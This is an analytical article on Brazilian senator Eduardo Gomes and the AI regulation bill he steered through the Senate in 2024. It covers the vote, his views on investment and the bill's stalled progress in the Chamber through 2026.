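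The full Senate approved the urgency request the same day but did not vote on the bill until the following Tuesday, 10 December. Senators filed another 45 amendments in the meantime, 30 of them from Esperidião Amin, who later withdrew 14. Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The PL, the PT and the Progressistas (PP) had each requested a separate vote on one amendment, which could have let either side reopen the deal, but all three withdrew their requests.

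The Senate then passed the substitute text by symbolic vote, with one change of wording. Four senators recorded their opposition: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. Mourão had been Bolsonaro's vice-president and Malta belonged to the PL, so Gomes had not won over all of his own side. Nobody can say how many others would have opposed the bill in a recorded vote. But the parties could have forced separate votes and chose not to, so the agreement among their leaders was clearly solid.

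In his report, Gomes also asked the Senate to shelve seven other AI bills that it had considered together with Pacheco's, including one the Chamber had already passed. The Senate did so. If it had amended the Chamber's bill instead, the Chamber would have had the final say on the changes. Because the Senate passed its own bill, any changes the Chamber makes must come back to the Senate for a decision.

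## What Gomes says about regulating AI, and his position since the Senate vote

On 8 November 2024, a month before the Senate passed the AI bill, Gomes spoke at a lunch in Brasília hosted by the local branch of Lide, an association of business leaders. He said that regulation must not take away Brazil's ability to compete, and that the country could not isolate itself with some *invencionice* (a contrived novelty) that drew money away from investment. Correio Braziliense's *IA como aliada da competitividade* (2024) also quotes him as saying that in the bill's early days "we had a car with one accelerator and 25 brakes".

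With the joke, Gomes was partly promoting his own work, since the version of the bill he presented later that month was easier on companies. At the lunch, he said he was consulting the national confederations of industry and commerce, technology companies, start-ups and President Lula.

Gomes defended the existing regulators on grounds of competence, saying there was no point in inventing an agency to supervise the financial system when the Central Bank already did so. The argument is strong for banking and telecommunications, which have had specialised supervisors for decades, but weaker for areas such as automated hiring that have no comparable agency. There the law would have to rely more on the ANPD, despite Gomes's doubts about it.

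Gomes also defended the Senate's slow pace. He promised that the text would not become obsolete, and said it would already be out of date if the Senate had passed it sooner. Gilberto Lima Junior, who runs an institute for technological innovation, was more pessimistic. He said that ChatGPT had appeared just after the jurists finished their work, and that the adjustments that followed had turned the text into a patchwork quilt. He worried about the legal uncertainty for business.

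Gomes was right that waiting had let senators take newer systems into account, but his promise about obsolescence was rash. Two years later Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, said ordinary legislation could not permanently keep up with the technology. Borges (2026) reports in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* that Ribeiro wanted flexible rules that allow frequent updates.

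Gomes spoke about regulating AI again at Lide conferences in 2025 and 2026, which *Correio Braziliense* both co-organised and reported on. His audience there was executives, so he was likely to talk a good deal about investment. In the Senate in April 2024, he had talked more about disinformation and children's dependence on AI.

### The risks he names

At the 2025 conference Gomes said that the way to irritate any AI specialist was to call the technology "extended intelligence". He evidently agreed with the term, adding that AI would always depend on reality to be part of people's lives. *Os desafios dos data centers* (Pati and Rocha, 2025) also reports that Gomes, who had spent 16 months steering an AI bill through the Senate, complained that the debate about AI had for a time been a way of avoiding the issue that really tormented Brazilians, sex crimes on the internet.

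Gomes wanted legislation to be clear and simple, and offered Brazil's general data protection law as a model of effective policy against sex crimes. It is an odd model, because the law mainly governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data.

At a special Senate session on data protection in August 2026, Gomes said that AI had changed the challenges in that field, according to Senado Notícias' *Eduardo Gomes* (2026).

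Gomes sounded more worried at Lide's ninth Brasília Summit on 11 November 2026, where he said that humans must control AI and the pace of its development. He named rapid development, espionage and possible "excesses" as concerns, and mentioned health care and direct services to the public as sensitive areas for legislators. He said that both a lack of rules and inadequate rules could cause problems (Borges, 2026, *Senador Eduardo Gomes defende regulação da IA com controle humanoo*).

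This is the closest Gomes came at any of these events to the idea of losing control of AI, but the connection is weak, since a person can want humans to set the pace of a technology without believing that it might escape their control. None of his reported remarks at these events describes AI systems acting against their operators or a large-scale catastrophe.

Others raised the subject in front of him or on the same programme. At the 2024 lunch the host, Paulo Octávio, spoke of the challenge of keeping superintelligent machines aligned with human values and interests. The newspaper's account has no response from Gomes on that point. At the 2026 summit Ribeiro said that AI companies themselves sometimes struggled to control their systems, and that industry leaders, including some in the United States, had expressed concern about "the risk of loss of control".

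The difference may be in wording, since both men want people to stay in charge. But only Ribeiro gave a reason to doubt that people will.

### Did the bill deter investment?

The business case against the bill is that strict rules raise the cost of developing and using AI in Brazil, so companies will invest elsewhere. Some costs are easy to identify. Developers would have to disclose the copyrighted works they had used, and authors could refuse permission to use their work. Caldero (2026) notes in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that developers would also have to pay rights holders. Other costs, such as the legal uncertainty that worried Lima, are harder to estimate.

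Ronaldo Caiado, then governor of Goiás, made the case most bluntly at the 2025 conference, where Gomes also spoke. He called the bill a step backwards and compared it to a car with brakes but no engine. Gomes had told much the same joke about the draft he inherited, so Caiado was in effect saying that Gomes had not removed enough of its restrictions. He also argued that the European Union, which had invented this kind of law, was already giving up on it. That was an exaggeration, since the EU's AI Act was in force and obligations for general-purpose models had begun to apply that August.

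Some industry representatives were less hostile. Marcos Ferrari, president of the telecommunications association Conexis Brasil Digital, wanted a law that protected human dignity and fundamental rights without preventing innovation.

Gomes replied that the critics had been wrong, because companies had kept investing and the big technology firms had kept expanding since the Senate approved the bill.

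The main problem with this reply is that the bill was not law. No company had yet paid an author under it, answered to a new regulator or met any of its duties for high-risk systems. The critics had predicted what would happen once companies had to comply, so ten months of waiting for the Chamber could not test their prediction.

The reply has some merit, because companies plan ahead. A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a company that expected ruinous rules might have held back as soon as the Senate voted. If investment continued, the vote at least did not cause a widespread withdrawal. But companies may also have expected the Chamber to soften or delay the bill. They had other reasons to invest too, since demand for AI was growing worldwide and the federal government had recently launched Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. The published account includes no figures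 from Gomes, and even strong investment figures would not show how much companies would have invested without the bill.

Caiado's evidence was no better. He cited investment in Goiás and its more than 600 start-ups, which is weak evidence about a federal law that did not yet exist. Judging by Ferrari's numbers, Brazil's difficulties seem to predate the bill. He said the country had 192 data centres, 90% of them in São Paulo, that Latin America had only 2% of the world's total, and that 70% of data was stored in Virginia, in the United States.

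Gomes hedged his own reply, and may not have entirely believed it. In the same speech he said that the Chamber stage called for "legislative intelligence" and that legislators needed to reconsider the text in light of investment costs. They would have had less need to do so if the bill had been harmless to investment. He also wanted the federal government to set out a policy for promoting the industry, with Congress taking part.

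By November 2026 he was playing down the danger of capital flight. He joked that anyone afraid to invest in Brazil would have to invest in Paraguay, and said Brazil's biggest business owners were still willing to invest at home. He was talking about Brazil after the elections, not about AI rules, and his argument applies better to businesses rooted in Brazil than to a foreign technology company choosing where to build.

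### The wait in the Chamber

At the November 2024 lunch, Gomes predicted that the Senate could vote that year and that both houses would approve the bill by the middle of 2025. The Senate voted 32 days after the lunch, but the Chamber missed his predicted date by at least 17 months.

In February 2025 Gomes became first vice-president of the Senate, who stands in when its president is away. He had run for the vice-presidency in 2021 but withdrew. He won it this time as a member of the largest opposition party, which fits his reputation as someone both sides can deal with. Pacheco left the Senate presidency that month and has since left the Senate to become a minister of the federal audit court, the TCU.

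The Chamber set up a special committee on the bill in May 2025, with Ribeiro, a PP deputy from Paraíba, as rapporteur, so the committee had barely started when Gomes's deadline arrived. In October 2025 the Chamber still had no date for a vote.

The bill's best chance came in June 2026. Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, said in an interview that he would work for a committee vote by 9 June and then a floor vote. PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026) gives the end of the month as his target. On 9 June, he ruled out a vote that week. According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first.

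Motta had a practical reason to consult the Senate, which has the final say on this bill and could reject changes that took the Chamber months to write.

Ribeiro kept incentives for data centres, a popular subject, out of the bill. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that he wanted Congress to prioritise them in separate legislation. The incentives were close to the investment policy that Gomes had asked for, and keeping them separate meant that they would not have to wait for an agreement on AI.

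By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. Companies were left without a general AI law but had to meet strict and immediate requirements from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). So a court set the AI rules for an election in which Gomes was a candidate. At the start of October, deputies in the Chamber were still discussing his bill, by then with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

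At the November summit, Gomes said that a vote was still possible in 2026. He described the text more modestly than before, saying that the measure the Senate had approved signalled that AI already required important action, even though general regulation was not yet ready. He dated the Senate vote to the previous year, but apparently meant the 2024 vote on the AI bill. He credited the discussion of Pacheco's proposal with creating a political climate in which Congress could pass measures on technology.

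On 3 December 2026, the Câmara dos Deputados announced in *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* that it had approved a bill on competition in digital markets, separate from the AI bill. Motta stressed that the bill expressly forbids interference with content moderation or freedom of expression, which suggests that the dispute over online speech that Gomes had to settle in 2024 had not ended. It is hard to say whether the AI debate helped the digital markets bill pass.

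The AI bill was still pending. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, due to begin on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority. The Chamber agreed that day to fast-track 16 bills, including one on taxing data-centre services (Grandi, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, 2026). Ribeiro spent the next day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on a panel about the legal aspects of AI (PB Agora, *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global*, 2026). A vote on the AI bill before the recess was possible but looked unlikely.

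The bill will remain pending if deputies miss that date. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills at the end of a legislature, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate. Its temporary committees do end then, so the deputies who take office on 1 February 2027 might have to set up a new one and choose a rapporteur again.

Gomes has no formal part in the Chamber's work, and at the summit he said that each house should respect the other's responsibilities. He could have more influence at the next stage. He is the Senate's vice-president and a full member of its committee on communication and digital law, and he knows the compromises in the text better than almost anyone still in the Senate. If the Chamber sends back an amended bill, he would be an obvious choice to handle it. His remarks about investment costs suggest that he would accept a somewhat less strict version than the one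 he wrote.

### A second term

Gomes will be in the Senate for that stage whenever it comes, because Tocantins re-elected him on 4 October 2026 for a term that runs from 2027 to 2035. The other seat up for election, which Irajá Abreu had won in 2018, went to Alexandre Guimarães, a federal deputy from the MDB. Gomes's new alternates, Luiz Pastore and Lusinete Bispo, both belong to the PL.

Gomes does not seem to be known for AI in Tocantins. In its report on the election result, Senado Notícias summarised his work in the Senate as proposals on regional development, public administration, education and the economy, and did not mention the AI bill. The one proposal it singled out was a bill to transfer federally owned land in Tocantins to the state, which probably matters to more of his voters than the AI bill does. The report was a short election-night notice, so it is a poor guide to what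 he said during the campaign.
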